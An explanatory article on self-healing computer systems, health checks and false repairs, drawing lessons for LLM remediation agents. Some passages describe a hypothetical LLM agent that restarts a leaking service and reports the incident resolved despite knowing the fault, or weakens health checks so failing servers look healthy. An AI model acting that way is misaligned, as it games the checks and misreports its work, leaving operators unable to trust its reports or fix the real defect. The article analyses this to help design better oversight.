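# Repairs That Satisfy the Monitor but Not Its Purpose: Lessons from Self-Healing Systems for LLM Remediation Agents

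## Self-healing systems and the gap between a quiet monitor and a repaired system

A self-healing system is a computer system that detects and repairs its own faults with little or no human help. Examples include a cluster manager that restarts crashed programs and a storage array that switches to a spare disk. Every such system contains a monitor, the component that reads measurements of the system and reports whether it is healthy. These reports determine when a repair starts and usually also whether it counts as successful. But the monitor measures only part of the system, so a repair can change its report from unhealthy to healthy while the original defect, or the damage it caused, remains. Engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone gave repair work to large language models (LLMs), and the terms they used to describe it still apply.

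### Where self-healing comes from

Self-healing grew out of fault-tolerant computing. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner wrote that the surest check on a computation was to have separate computers repeat it, preferably by different methods. Electronic computers of the late 1940s and early 1950s had unreliable parts, so their builders ran units in pairs and compared the results, or ran three and took a vote. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined this kind of redundancy with error detection, diagnosis and recovery, and called the result a fault-tolerant system. By 1969 researchers were modelling "self-repairing" computers that switched in standby spares.

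IBM turned the idea into an industrial programme. In March 2001 Paul Horn, its head of research, presented "autonomic computing" to the National Academy of Engineering, naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious thought. IBM published its *autonomic computing* manifesto in October, in response to the growing complexity of computer systems. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) attributed about 40 percent of computer outages to operator error, and cited an estimate that companies spent a third to a half of their IT budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the research agenda. Systems would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves under goals that administrators set. To heal itself, a system would diagnose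 a problem from its log files, match the diagnosis against known software patches, install the right one and retest.

Whether self-healing was new is debatable. Koopman (2003), in *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space*, left the question open, while Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, listed self-healing as a synonym for fault tolerance. Keromytis (2007), in *Characterizing Self-Healing Software Systems*, distinguished the two on the grounds that self-healing tries to eliminate or at least mitigate the root cause, whereas fault tolerance generally only brings the system to a state from which it can resume. This distinction is useful because a system that has resumed can look identical on a monitor to one whose root cause is gone. IBM's own definition, from Ganek and Corbi, blurs the distinction by asking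 that a self-healing system return a repaired component to service without any "apparent" disruption, which defines the goal by what an observer can see.

### Faults, errors and failures

Failure, error and fault have separate meanings in this field. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault can lie dormant for years before it produces an error, and an error can be latent, meaning present but undetected.

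A hypothetical checkout service for an online shop holds 100 database connections and lends one to each request. A bug sometimes prevents a connection from being returned, so the service leaks 2 connections a minute. The bug is the fault. The shrinking pool is the error, and it is latent because nobody counts the available connections. After 50 minutes no connections are left and customers cannot pay, which is the failure. An alert on failed checkouts fires 5 minutes later. A restart takes 30 seconds and restores all 100 connections.

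The service also has a health page, which a monitor requests at short intervals to check whether the service is up. The page returns "OK" as long as the web server is running. It does not query the database, so it keeps returning "OK" throughout the outage.

### The loop and the state on which it closes

Kephart and Chess split a self-managing component into a managed element, here the checkout service, and an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager works in four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004) describes each step in more detail.

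The manager monitors by collecting details through a sensor and organising them into a situation that needs analysis, here failed checkouts that have stayed above their limit for 5 minutes. It then analyses the situation to determine whether something has to change, for instance by looking it up in a symptom database, a file of text patterns with a known solution beside each. It creates or selects a plan, in this case a restart, and executes it through an effector, the interface that changes the managed element. All four steps share knowledge that includes the symptoms and the administrators' policies. Telford gives a sample policy that applies to servers of a certain type and restarts an application after the event "application stopped". The policy has no entry for why the application stopped or for evidence that the restart fixed the problem.

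After the restart, the monitor takes its next reading, and if the reading is good, the manager has nothing left to do. Telford calls this a control loop "driven by circumstances observed in the system", and those observations can differ from the system's true state. Let *x* be the true state and *y* = *h*(*x*) the sensor's reading. The manager chooses its action from *y* and its stored knowledge, and it stops when *y* is in the set of readings that count as healthy. The shop's owner wants *x* to be in the set of healthy states. These two conditions agree only if *h* maps every healthy state to a good reading and every unhealthy state to a bad one. The health page fails this test because it returns "OK" for a pool of 100 connections and for a pool of none. No manager can distinguish those two states from that reading alone.

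Stored knowledge can fill only part of the gap. According to Koopman, a system's knowledge of itself is limited by what its designers built in, what one component can learn about another, and how outdated the stored description has become as the system changed.

A better loop tests its repairs before adopting them. In the version Keromytis describes, the system generates candidate fixes and tries each one by running a prepared set of tests or replaying earlier traffic, including the input that triggered the fault. Testing narrows the gap between *x* and *y* but doesn't close it, because a test result is also a reading.

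The standard definition of recovery has the same limit. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell define recovery as bringing a system to a state without *detected* errors and without faults that can become active again. They divide it into error handling and fault handling. Error handling clears the bad state, for example by restoring a saved good state, while fault handling diagnoses the cause, isolates it and reconfigures the system around it. Restarting the checkout service does only the error handling, and even a recovery that did both could leave an undetected error behind.

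### True health and reported health

A system is healthy or it is not, and its monitor reports it healthy or does not, which gives four combinations.

| True state | Reported state | What engineers call it | In the checkout service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Normal operation | Nothing leaks, customers pay, the alert is quiet |
| Healthy | Unhealthy | False alarm | Banks decline a batch of stolen cards, and the alert counts them as failed checkouts |
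| Unhealthy | Unhealthy | Signalled failure | Minute 55: customers cannot pay and the alert fires |
| Unhealthy | Healthy | Unsignalled failure | Minutes 50 to 55 on the alert; the entire outage on the health page |

Avižienis and colleagues identify two ways a detection mechanism can fail, the false alarm and the unsignalled failure. Unsignalled failures cause much of the harm in large cloud systems. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the major availability breakdowns in these systems to subtle underlying faults rather than to components that stop cleanly, and calls the key feature of such failures differential observability. In a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) presented cases from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the system's own failure detectors may not detect the problem. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives a simple example in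 which probes inside a data centre find the service working well, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get their requests through an overwhelmed firewall.

A false repair is a change after which the monitor reports health although the fault, its damage or some new damage remains. It moves the system to the bottom row of the table, usually from the row above, where the failure was visible until the repair removed the only sign of it. A false repair can also start from a false alarm, when an unnecessary action breaks something the monitor does not measure.

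"Healthy" has to mean more here than that customers can pay now, because they can pay one minute after a restart even though the service will fail 49 minutes later. The restart is still a good mitigation, which is an action that ends or reduces the harm to users whether or not it removes the fault. The shop shouldn't stay closed while a programmer looks for the bug. The mistake is closing the incident afterwards. True health is also not always a plain fact. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a service can comply with its written specification and still fail its users, and that it may take judgment to decide when this has happened.

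### Five routes to a false repair

Restarting a system is the simplest way to clear a symptom without repairing the fault. Keromytis raises this objection to the common defence of killing a program under attack, which leaves the system open to the same fault after the restart and may also lose the program's accumulated state. Redundancy can also hide a fault, without any visible event. When spare components outvote a broken one, users see correct output, and the masking can conceal what Avižienis and colleagues call "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy".

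A repair can also silence an alert by removing the function that failed. For example, disabling a shop's checkout stops alerts about failed checkouts because none can be attempted. Dropping functions is acceptable engineering when it is done openly. Koopman counts shedding tasks among the normal ways to degrade, and Avižienis and colleagues have the system signal its reduced mode to the user. Without that signal, the monitor shows a healthy system even though customers can't check out.

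Sometimes a repair moves the damage elsewhere. Raising the pool from 100 connections to 1,000 postpones the checkout's failure from minute 50 to minute 500, but long before then the leak may have used up the connections that every other program sharing the database needs. Koopman observes that one can heal a component without considering the others only if the system is completely linear, so that its overall behaviour follows directly from that of its parts. Few systems meet this condition. Kephart and Chess themselves describe a component that responds to a failing supplier by finding a new one, without trying to diagnose the failure. The component then works, but the supplier is still broken for every other component that uses it.

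An operator, or a program with the same permissions, can also change the measurement by raising the alert's limit or attaching the alert to the health page. The system will then be reported as healthy while customers still can't pay. Telford's architecture does not rule this out. One of its building blocks, the touchpoint, contains both the sensor and the effector, and it reaches the managed element through that element's logs, configuration files and commands. An action through the effector can therefore change what the sensor later returns.

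Finally, a check can pass an unrepaired system because it runs too early. A minute after the restart, the pool holds 98 connections and the checkout passes any test of whether a customer can pay, including tests that use the database. To expose the leak, a check would have to count connections or wait most of an hour under normal traffic. Koopman notes that designers can make a system exercise all its parts periodically, so that accumulated faults show up within a bounded time, but that not all systems can detect every fault this way.

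### Three origins

The same false repair can arise from a rule, a search or a model, and the remedy depends on which.

A fixed rule produces false repairs because its inputs do not distinguish a repaired system from one whose monitor has gone quiet. Telford's restart policy triggers whenever its conditions hold, without comparing alternatives. A better sensor would prevent many of its false repairs.

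A search compares many candidate fixes and keeps those that pass a test. Suppose one candidate in a hundred passes without repairing anything. A search through 100 independent candidates then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such fix, and a search through 300 has a 95 percent chance. Keeping such a fix is gaming, which means selecting an action because it passes the check and not because it repairs the system. Gaming requires no intent. The best-known cases come from automatic program repair. More computing power makes the problem worse here unless the test also improves.

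When an LLM agent clears an alert without fixing the fault, ignorance may no longer be the explanation. The agent may read the checkout service's code, find the leak, and also work out that a restart would clear the alert. If it then restarts the service and reports the incident resolved, it does so despite having the information to do otherwise. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a trained model obtains the score or the approval without doing the intended task. The state of the system afterwards does not show how the failure arose, since a rule, a search and an LLM can all leave the same restarted service with the same leak. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read and which other actions were open to it.

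Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The same can happen to a health signal once a process chooses repairs by their effect on that signal.

Early writers on self-healing rarely discussed gaming. Kephart and Chess came closest. They expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human errors but to magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals, and they expected such errors to be hard to trace. They asked engineers to ensure that goals represent what people really want and that systems behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. But they were concerned with mistaken administrators and attackers who tamper with policies, and did not consider an autonomic manager that satisfies a correctly entered goal in a useless way. The lessons for LLM agents therefore have to come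 from results about weak checks, such as detectors that miss failures and tests that wrong programs pass, and applying those results to agents requires an argument.

Those writers warned more clearly that the healing layer can itself fail. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because the mechanisms that provide it also need protection from faults. Designers therefore replicate the voters that compare results and build checkers that check themselves. Avižienis and colleagues attribute imperfect protection to bugs in the protective mechanisms and to assumptions about faults that don't match the faults that occur in operation. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2006) add that automatic repair decisions may be faster, but a wrong one can have large effects that are slow to correct. The checkout service already has a weakness caused by a mistaken assumption.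 Its health page has no bug and does what its programmer intended, but the programmer assumed that a service works if its web server answers.

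## How health checks lose touch with the service they measure

Other health signals rely on assumptions similar to the one behind the checkout service's health page. Each uses an easily observed event as evidence about the whole service, and the simplest signals rely on the largest assumptions.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that counts down independently of the program running on the processor. The program must reset the counter before it reaches zero, or the hardware restarts the machine. Engineers put these timers in devices that have to recover with nobody present, such as satellites and pump controllers. If the counter never reaches zero, the program is still running the instruction that resets it, but the rest of the program may not be working.

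The placement of that instruction therefore determines what the timer measures. Suppose a pump controller has a one-second countdown and a main task that reads a pressure sensor and adjusts a valve. The task sometimes takes longer than a second, so the watchdog restarts a controller that has no fault. To stop the restarts, the programmer moves the reset into the timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware triggers every 10 milliseconds whatever else the processor is doing. The restarts stop, but if the main task later hangs while waiting for the sensor, the interrupt keeps resetting the countdown, so the watchdog doesn't restart the controller and the valve stays where it was.

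The usual remedy is to have each task set its own flag after it finishes a round. A supervising routine resets the countdown only if every flag is set, then clears them all, so a single hung task lets the countdown expire. A flag set before the work would show only that the task had started, and tasks that run at different speeds need separate deadlines. Even a careful version misses a task that finishes on time with a wrong answer, for example because the pressure sensor is stuck on one value.

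The same mistake can occur in server software that has no watchdog hardware. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes processes in which a critical thread gets stuck while the other threads, including the failure detector, keep running.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends over the network at fixed intervals. Its arrival proves that the machine has power, the network is carrying messages, and the code that sends heartbeats is running. If a heartbeat is missing, the network may have failed rather than the machine, so designers make receivers wait before treating the machine as dead. HDFS, a widely used distributed file system, marks a storage server as stale after 30 seconds without a heartbeat and as dead only after 12 minutes.

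Sterritt and Bustard (2006), in *A health-check model for autonomic systems based on a pulse monitor*, proposed adding a state to the message. They took the idea from NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which sent one of several tones to indicate how urgently ground staff should contact it. Their "pulse" distinguishes five states: healthy, active, injured, incapacitated and dead. This gives a receiver earlier warning, but only of problems that the component has detected in itself. A file server that hasn't detected its own corrupted files will keep reporting that it is healthy.

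An outage of ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use for coordination, shows that heartbeats can continue when part of a service has failed. In one production cluster, clients could still read data but could no longer write it, although the leader, the server that handles all writes, still exchanged heartbeats with its followers. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) explain in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* that the leader held a lock while sending a snapshot of its data to another server over the network. A network fault blocked the transfer, so the leader never released the lock and no update could proceed. They report that the leader also kept answering "imok" to "ruok", the command administrators use to test it.

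Lou and colleagues examined 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five server programs. In a partial failure, a process keeps running but loses some of its functions. In 48 cases, some function was stuck while the heartbeat could still respond in time. Another 17 were severe slowdowns, and 15 were silent, with lost or wrong data and no error message. The researchers drew the sample from bug reports marked critical and discarded complete crashes, so these figures don't measure how common partial failures are. They are unlikely to be rare, though, since *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) reports 20 new bugs of this kind in the latest releases of six popular and extensively tested systems.

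### Shallow and deep probes

A monitor probes a service by sending it a request and checking the reply. Kubernetes, a cluster manager that many companies use to run their services, has three types of probe. According to *Health Checks and Readiness*, liveness probes control restarts, readiness probes control whether a process receives traffic, and startup probes delay the other two until the program has started. The engineer has to decide how much of the service each probe tests.

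*Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, classifies health checks by how much they test. Liveness checks show little more than that a server can respond to something like a ping. Local or "shallow" checks test the server itself, for instance whether it can write to its disk. Dependency or "deep" checks also test the other services the server needs, such as a database.

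A shallow health check misses a broken dependency. In a demonstration by AWS, a changed setting makes a group of web servers look for a database table that doesn't exist. The servers can no longer produce the recommendations users request, but they all still pass their health checks because the checks always return success.

A broken server that passes its health check can receive more traffic than the working ones. Suppose nine working servers each take 200 milliseconds per request, and a tenth, broken server rejects each request in 2 milliseconds. If the load balancer, the component that distributes requests, keeps the same number in progress on every server, the broken one finishes 100 requests for each one a working server finishes. It therefore receives 100 of every 109 requests, or about 92 percent.

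Deep checks catch broken dependencies, but they can also fail healthy servers when the fault is elsewhere. Suppose the online shop runs ten copies of its checkout service, all using one database, and the database slows down for a minute. If the liveness probe queries the database, all ten probes time out and Kubernetes restarts ten healthy processes. As they come back, they open 1,000 new connections to the already slow database. API Playbook's *Observability & Reliability* calls this a restart storm and recommends shallow liveness probes and deep readiness probes. The shallow liveness probes prevent the restarts, but a deep readiness probe can still take all ten copies out of service at once.

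Cloudsoft's *Consequences of Bad Health Checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes a customer whose health page included a check that the database was reachable. Under very heavy load the database slowed down and the checks timed out, so the load balancer removed the application servers and an automatic scaler replaced them. The application was completely unavailable for a few minutes, database load fell to zero, and the cycle repeated.

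AWS's main protection against this is to "fail open". When all of a load balancer's targets fail their health checks, it sends traffic to all of them anyway, according to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*. If each of ten servers has an independent 1 percent chance of being broken at a given moment, the chance that all ten are broken is 1 in 10²⁰. When all ten fail their checks at once, the cause is therefore much more likely to be something they share, such as the database, the network or the check itself, which removing the servers would not fix.

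Failing open also limits the damage when a health check tests too much. Lumigo's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus*, a summary of Amazon's article on implementing health checks, warns about "soft" dependencies, which a service calls only sometimes. If one checkout in fifty uses a gift card and the health check tests the gift-card service, a gift-card outage closes the shop to everyone unless the system fails open.

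The rule has gaps. It applies only when every server fails, so if nine of the ten time out and one happens to pass, that one receives all the traffic. It also controls only where traffic goes, not whether servers are replaced, which may be why it did not help Cloudsoft's customer, whose scaler was replacing the servers at the same time. Health checks can also fluctuate, as in the AWS outage of October 2025, when they repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back.

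A remediation agent that can edit health checks could make every server in these examples look healthy by replacing a deep check with a shallow one. This is one reason to prevent the agent from changing monitoring settings.

### Evidence from a component's callers

Engineers can also monitor more measurements, such as memory use or queue length, but each needs a threshold. Before an AWS outage in October 2012, a memory leak grew unnoticed even though a monitor was tracking memory consumption. Huang and colleagues report that AWS attributed this to the difficulty of setting accurate alarms when a system's normal use keeps changing.

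Errors that other programs encounter are evidence that depends less on thresholds. During the ZooKeeper outage, the heartbeat monitor counted the leader as healthy while client programs timed out and followers that requested snapshots got errors. This mismatch is the differential observability that defines a gray failure. But programs usually retry, use an old result or close the connection without reporting the error.

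Huang and colleagues built Panorama to collect these errors. A tool finds calls between processes or threads in a program's source code and inserts code that reports whether each call succeeded. Each report identifies the observer, the component it was calling and what it was doing. Panorama groups the reports by observer and activity. It counts a group as unhealthy if the latest report is bad or if no more than half of the reports are good, and then takes a majority vote across observers.

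The researchers reproduced 15 gray failures from production in ZooKeeper, HDFS, and the databases Cassandra and HBase. Panorama detected all 15, each within 7 seconds. Together, the systems' built-in detectors and two detectors from earlier research found only one of the failures within 300 seconds, and that detection took 86 seconds. False alarms were rare. During 25 hours of normal operation, Panorama issued 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were unhealthy, all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting up.

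An early version of Panorama missed one of the failures. A corrupted network packet had made ZooKeeper try to allocate an enormous amount of memory, and the thread that processes incoming requests had stopped. Its caller didn't detect this because it only added each request to a queue, without waiting for the result. By default the queue could hold about 2.1 billion requests, so adding them kept succeeding, and Panorama counted each success as evidence that the stopped thread was healthy. Huang and colleagues fixed this by marking such a request as pending until another part of the program confirms that it has finished. If too many stay pending, Panorama counts them as failures.

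Panorama's majority vote can also be wrong, because it removes errors that observers make independently but not errors that they share. When one overloaded follower wrongly reported that the ZooKeeper leader was unhealthy, the other observers outvoted it. But when many followers were overloaded, Panorama wrongly reported the leader as unhealthy. An agent that acted on that report would restart the leader even though the fault was in the followers.

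### Checks that imitate the program

Callers can report only on the functions they call. Much of a server's work is invisible to them, such as merging old files or trimming logs. A failure in this work may not affect users for days.

Lou and colleagues designed a tool, OmegaGen, to test this internal work. It analyses a program's source code to find the parts that run continuously, then selects the operations in them that depend on the environment, such as disk writes, network calls and waits for a lock. It drops operations such as sorting, which programmers can test before release. OmegaGen turns the selected operations into small checks that run inside the same process on copies of its current data. The checks write to a test file in the same directory as the real files, so they don't damage those files but are still affected by a faulty disk. For the ZooKeeper outage, OmegaGen generated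 a check that writes a data record the way the leader does, which exposed the problem in about 4 seconds.

In tests, the generated checks detected 20 of 22 real partial failures in six systems, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. Lou and colleagues built four other kinds of detector for comparison. The best, which scanned logs and performance metrics, found 11 of the failures, and all four together found 14. A detector modelled on Panorama's observers missed 68 percent.

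That result does not necessarily contradict Panorama's perfect score, because the two tests used different failures. Each of Panorama's 15 failures had severely disrupted a service, for example by making all write requests fail. Many of OmegaGen's 22 affected internal functions, where clients could not immediately see the failure. Each team also chose the failures used to test its own tool, so neither detection rate can be assumed to hold for other systems.

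In one of the two failures that OmegaGen missed, a server could not find the address of a newly added machine and kept retrying forever. The faulty operation mostly built a data structure, so OmegaGen had classified it as safe and generated no check for it. The log-and-metric detector found both failures in about a second each, but in ZooKeeper 3.2 to 9.6 percent of its checks were false alarms, compared with less than 1 percent of the generated checks. A repair that must satisfy both kinds of check is harder to fake than one that must satisfy either alone.

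OmegaGen also found a previously unknown bug in what was then the latest version of ZooKeeper. The cluster occasionally hung while the administration tool still showed the leader as working. The flaw closely resembled the one behind the outage described above, and developers had overlooked it in neighbouring code when they fixed the original bug.

The generated checks detect operations that hang, slow down or raise an error. Their largest remaining gap is silent errors, in which an operation appears to succeed but produces the wrong result. The checks generally miss these errors, since detecting them requires specifying the right result. Lou's dissertation later addressed silent errors with a second tool, Oathkeeper, which draws on past failures.

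### Averages that leave users out

A rate calculated from accurate observations of individual requests can still mislead. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a minute, one from each of 1,000 users, and a fault makes 100 requests fail, so the success rate is 90 percent. A repair then blocks the 100 affected users before their requests reach the service.

| Situation | Requests received | Successes | Success rate | Successes as a share of the usual 1,000 |
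|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Fault | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Affected users cut off | 900 | 900 | 100% | 90% |

The repair has not helped anyone. The same 900 users succeed as before, and the success rate rises only because fewer users are counted. This can happen without anyone deliberately blocking users, because people who keep getting errors tend to give up.

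Google's engineers encountered related distortions in services such as Gmail and Drive. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one large group of users, the most active 1 percent produced 62 percent of all events, so the success rate mostly reflected their experience. Retries also distorted the rate. At a customer with more than 100,000 users, an outside application kept trying and failing to copy a few users' large mailboxes, which lowered the success rate for the whole organisation.

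Their alternative, user-uptime, measures time instead of requests and gives each user's minutes equal weight. For each user *u*, it adds up the time during which the service appeared to be working and the time during which it did not:

user-uptime = Σ uptime(*u*) / Σ (uptime(*u*) + downtime(*u*))

One measure of availability counts the service as up for a user after a successful request and down after a failed one, in each case until that user's next request. In a simulation with 10,000 users and a 15-minute outage in a one-hour period, this measure stayed close to the correct 75 percent even when users retried failed requests, while the success rate fell below 75 percent.

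Comparing the two measures helped Google identify a bad repair. Drive's availability dropped on day 4 of a 30-day period and did not recover until day 26. Either measure alone suggested a single long incident, but plotting them together showed that they diverged on day 18. The engineers discovered that an attempted fix for the first problem had introduced a second, which made client programs behave differently.

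Pinterest has also adopted user-uptime. In *User Uptime in Practice*, Mukherji (2021) objects that a success rate describes health from the server side, and that users who encounter an error may retry or switch to another part of the product.

But user-uptime might not expose the repair in the table. Hauer and colleagues ignore any gap between two requests that exceeds a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail, to avoid counting people who have gone on holiday. A user whose request fails therefore adds 29 minutes of downtime if they return after 29 minutes, but none if they return after 31. The 100 blocked users make no more requests that the servers can log, so they drop out of this measure too, and it rises to 100 percent. If the servers did log the blocked attempts as failures, user-uptime would count the downtime for as long as those users kept trying.

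Comparing the number of successes with the usual number, as in the last column of the table, reveals the loss in either case. But this requires a forecast of normal demand, which can be wrong on a public holiday or during a sale.

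## Restarts and other repairs that clear the symptom

For 50 minutes after a restart, the checkout service passes nearly all of these checks. It sends heartbeats, answers deep probes and completes the usual number of payments while the leak continues. Even so, engineers have good reasons to restart a failing program before they know the cause.

### Why restarting works

A running program accumulates state, such as open connections, queues, locks and half-finished requests, and the error that a fault produces is usually somewhere in that state. A restart discards all of it. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) points out that a restart reclaims leaked resources, works even if the broken program doesn't respond, and returns the software to its start state, often the state programmers understand and have tested best.

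Restoring a saved copy of the program's state is less reliable than restarting. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* reports that earlier researchers found this method recovered relatively few existing applications without application-specific knowledge. The saved copy may already contain the corruption that caused the failure, whereas a restart amounts to restoring a copy made before the program had done anything.

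Whether the failure returns after a restart depends on the type of fault. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* starts from database researcher Jim Gray's division of faults into deterministic and transient. A transient fault causes a failure only under an unusual coincidence, such as two threads reaching the same data in an unlucky order, which may not recur for months after a restart. A deterministic fault causes a failure every time the program receives the same input, so the restarted program fails again if that input is still waiting. The checkout service's leak fits neither description well, because the bug is always present but takes 50 minutes to do any harm.

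Engineers call this gradual decline software aging. Castelli (2001) lists typical causes, including memory leaks, threads that never end, unreleased file locks and accumulated rounding errors. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping an aging program before it fails and immediately restarting it in a clean state, preferably when it has little work to do. They had seen telecommunications billing programs crash or hang after running for a long time. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, wrote that rejuvenation "prevents (or at least postpones)" the crash. In the checkout service, restarting only postpones it.

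### Recovering before diagnosing

A restart discards good state along with bad. If a program holds new orders in memory for a few seconds before writing them to disk, a restart during those seconds loses them. Designers build crash-only software to survive being killed at any moment. They divide it into small, isolated components and keep all important data outside them, in databases and similar stores. Callers retry requests that get no answer, and components hold resources on leases that expire unless renewed.

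Candea and colleagues used this design to restart single components, a technique they called microrebooting. They converted an online auction program into a crash-only version named eBid, ran it with 500 simulated users and measured how long each kind of restart took.

| What restarts | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| One ordinary component | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| A group of five components that depend on each other | 0.8 seconds |
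| The web front end | 1.0 second |
| All of eBid | 7.7 seconds |
| The whole process, including the server software that hosts eBid | 19.1 seconds |

They then injected three faults, ten minutes apart. Restarting the whole process each time caused 11,752 requests to fail, an average of 3,917 per recovery. With microreboots, 233 requests failed, an average of 78 per recovery.

These numbers are a strong reason to act before anyone understands the failure. When the researchers delayed recovery, 102 requests failed in the first second of waiting, more than a microreboot loses. Forty-nine useless microreboots followed by one useful one lose about 50 × 78 = 3,900 requests, slightly fewer than a single correct process restart. Users would therefore be no worse off even if the monitor were wrong 98 percent of the time. Candea and colleagues also cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of the bugs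 that appear in production have no fix available when they occur.

They did not offer restarts as a substitute for finding the cause. Their recovery manager, the program that chose the repairs, tried the smallest restart first and moved to larger ones if the failure persisted. It called a human administrator when nothing worked or when it detected the same failure recurring.

Candea and colleagues found no systematic study of faults in production systems of this kind, so they injected the faults that contacts in industry described as common. Their finding that microreboots cure most failures depends on that advice. They also distinguished "resuscitation", after which the system serves requests again, from recovery, after which its database is also correct. For 6 of the 26 kinds of injected fault, the system resumed service but someone still had to repair the database by hand. To catch such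 cases, they sent every request to a second, undamaged copy of eBid and compared the answers. This comparison was the only detector they used that could catch a changed dollar amount in a bid. Few production services have an undamaged copy to compare with, so their monitors would report resuscitation as recovery.

A microreboot might not even have helped the checkout service. In the prototype, it did not reset anything the hosting server held for the application, such as the database connection pool. If the shop's connections were in such a pool, only a restart of the whole process would restore them.

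### What a scheduled restart hides

Availability is the share of time during which a service works:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

Suppose the shop restarts the checkout service each time the alert fires. The service works for 50 minutes, fails for 5 minutes before the alert, and takes half a minute to restart. Its availability is 50 / 55.5, or about 90.1 percent. Customers face about 26 outages a day, and engineers receive an alert for each one.

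If the shop instead restarts the service every 45 minutes, availability rises to 45 / 45.5, about 98.9 percent, and daily downtime falls from 143 minutes to 16. Customers are much better off. But 10 connections are still free at each restart, so the pool never runs out, the alert never fires and nobody learns of the leak.

The schedule can also hide a worsening leak. If heavier traffic raises the leak from 2 connections a minute to 2.4, the pool runs out after 41.7 minutes and customers can't pay for the 3.3 minutes before the next restart. Availability falls to 41.7 / 45.5, about 91.6 percent. The shop now has 32 outages a day, but the alert doesn't fire because it requires 5 minutes of failed checkouts and each outage, including the restart, lasts less than 4.

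### Honest mitigation and concealment

A scheduled restart is an honest mitigation only if the information in those 26 daily alerts still reaches someone who can fix the bug. Otherwise, it conceals the bug. The alerts showed how often the failure returned, and they were annoying enough to make somebody look for the cause. A scheduled restart removes that information and the pressure to investigate, so the shop has to record the recurring failure in another way.

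Counting restarts can reveal a worsening leak when an alert triggers them, because they become more frequent as the leak gets worse. Scheduled restarts happen 32 times a day whether or not the service leaks. The log therefore also needs evidence that the problem recurs, in this case the number of free connections just before each restart. That number is about 10 with the original leak and 0 with the worse one. If someone fixes the bug, it stays near 100, minus the connections customers are using.

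A restart can help locate the fault. Candea and colleagues tested a rejuvenation service that restarted components whenever free memory fell below about 350 megabytes and recorded how much memory each restart released. They had planted leaks in two components and set the service to restart those two last. After one round, the service had moved both to the top of its list. Engineers can get similar evidence from the checkout service by saving the list of requests holding connections before a restart erases it.

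The log also needs a defect record that describes the leak, names a person responsible for it, and stays open however many restarts succeed. Without one, the readings accumulate and nobody has to act on them. An LLM agent that restarts the service whenever the alert fires needs the same three records, especially if it starts each incident with no memory of the last.

Candea and colleagues argue, reasonably, that software is easier to write if fast recovery allows it to fail more often. But fast recovery also leaves a team little reason to investigate any one failure. They calculate that a cluster of 24 servers could fail 683 times a year, or almost twice a day, and still serve 99.9999 percent of requests if it used microreboots, compared with 23 times a year if it used process restarts.

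### Failure-oblivious computing

Some repairs keep a program running through an error without restarting it. In 2004, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tested a radical version in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. C programs can read or write past the end of a block of memory. Such a write ordinarily overwrites neighbouring data, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Safer compilers insert checks that stop the program at the first invalid access. The researchers' compiler inserted the same checks but let the program continue, discarding each invalid write and making up a value for each invalid read.

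They tried it on five widely used programs with known security holes. In each program, certain inputs were too long for the memory set aside for them.

| Program | Input that overflowed | What happened once the excess was discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Pine, a mail reader | Sender names containing many special characters | The message list used a shortened name, and opening the message showed the full one |
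| Apache, a web server | Web addresses that a rewriting rule split into more than ten parts | Nothing, because rules can refer to only ten parts |
| Sendmail, a mail carrier | Specially crafted mail addresses | A later length check rejected the address |
| Midnight Commander, a file manager | Several links inside one archive | The program displayed the links as broken |
| Mutt, a mail reader | Folder names that grew when Mutt converted them to another encoding | The mail server replied that the folder did not exist, and other folders still opened |

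All five survived. In Pine and Apache, the lost data did not affect the result. In the other three, the shortened data caused an error that the programmers had anticipated. Rinard and colleagues attribute the success to short error propagation distances. A server handles each request largely on its own, so damage to one rarely affects the next.

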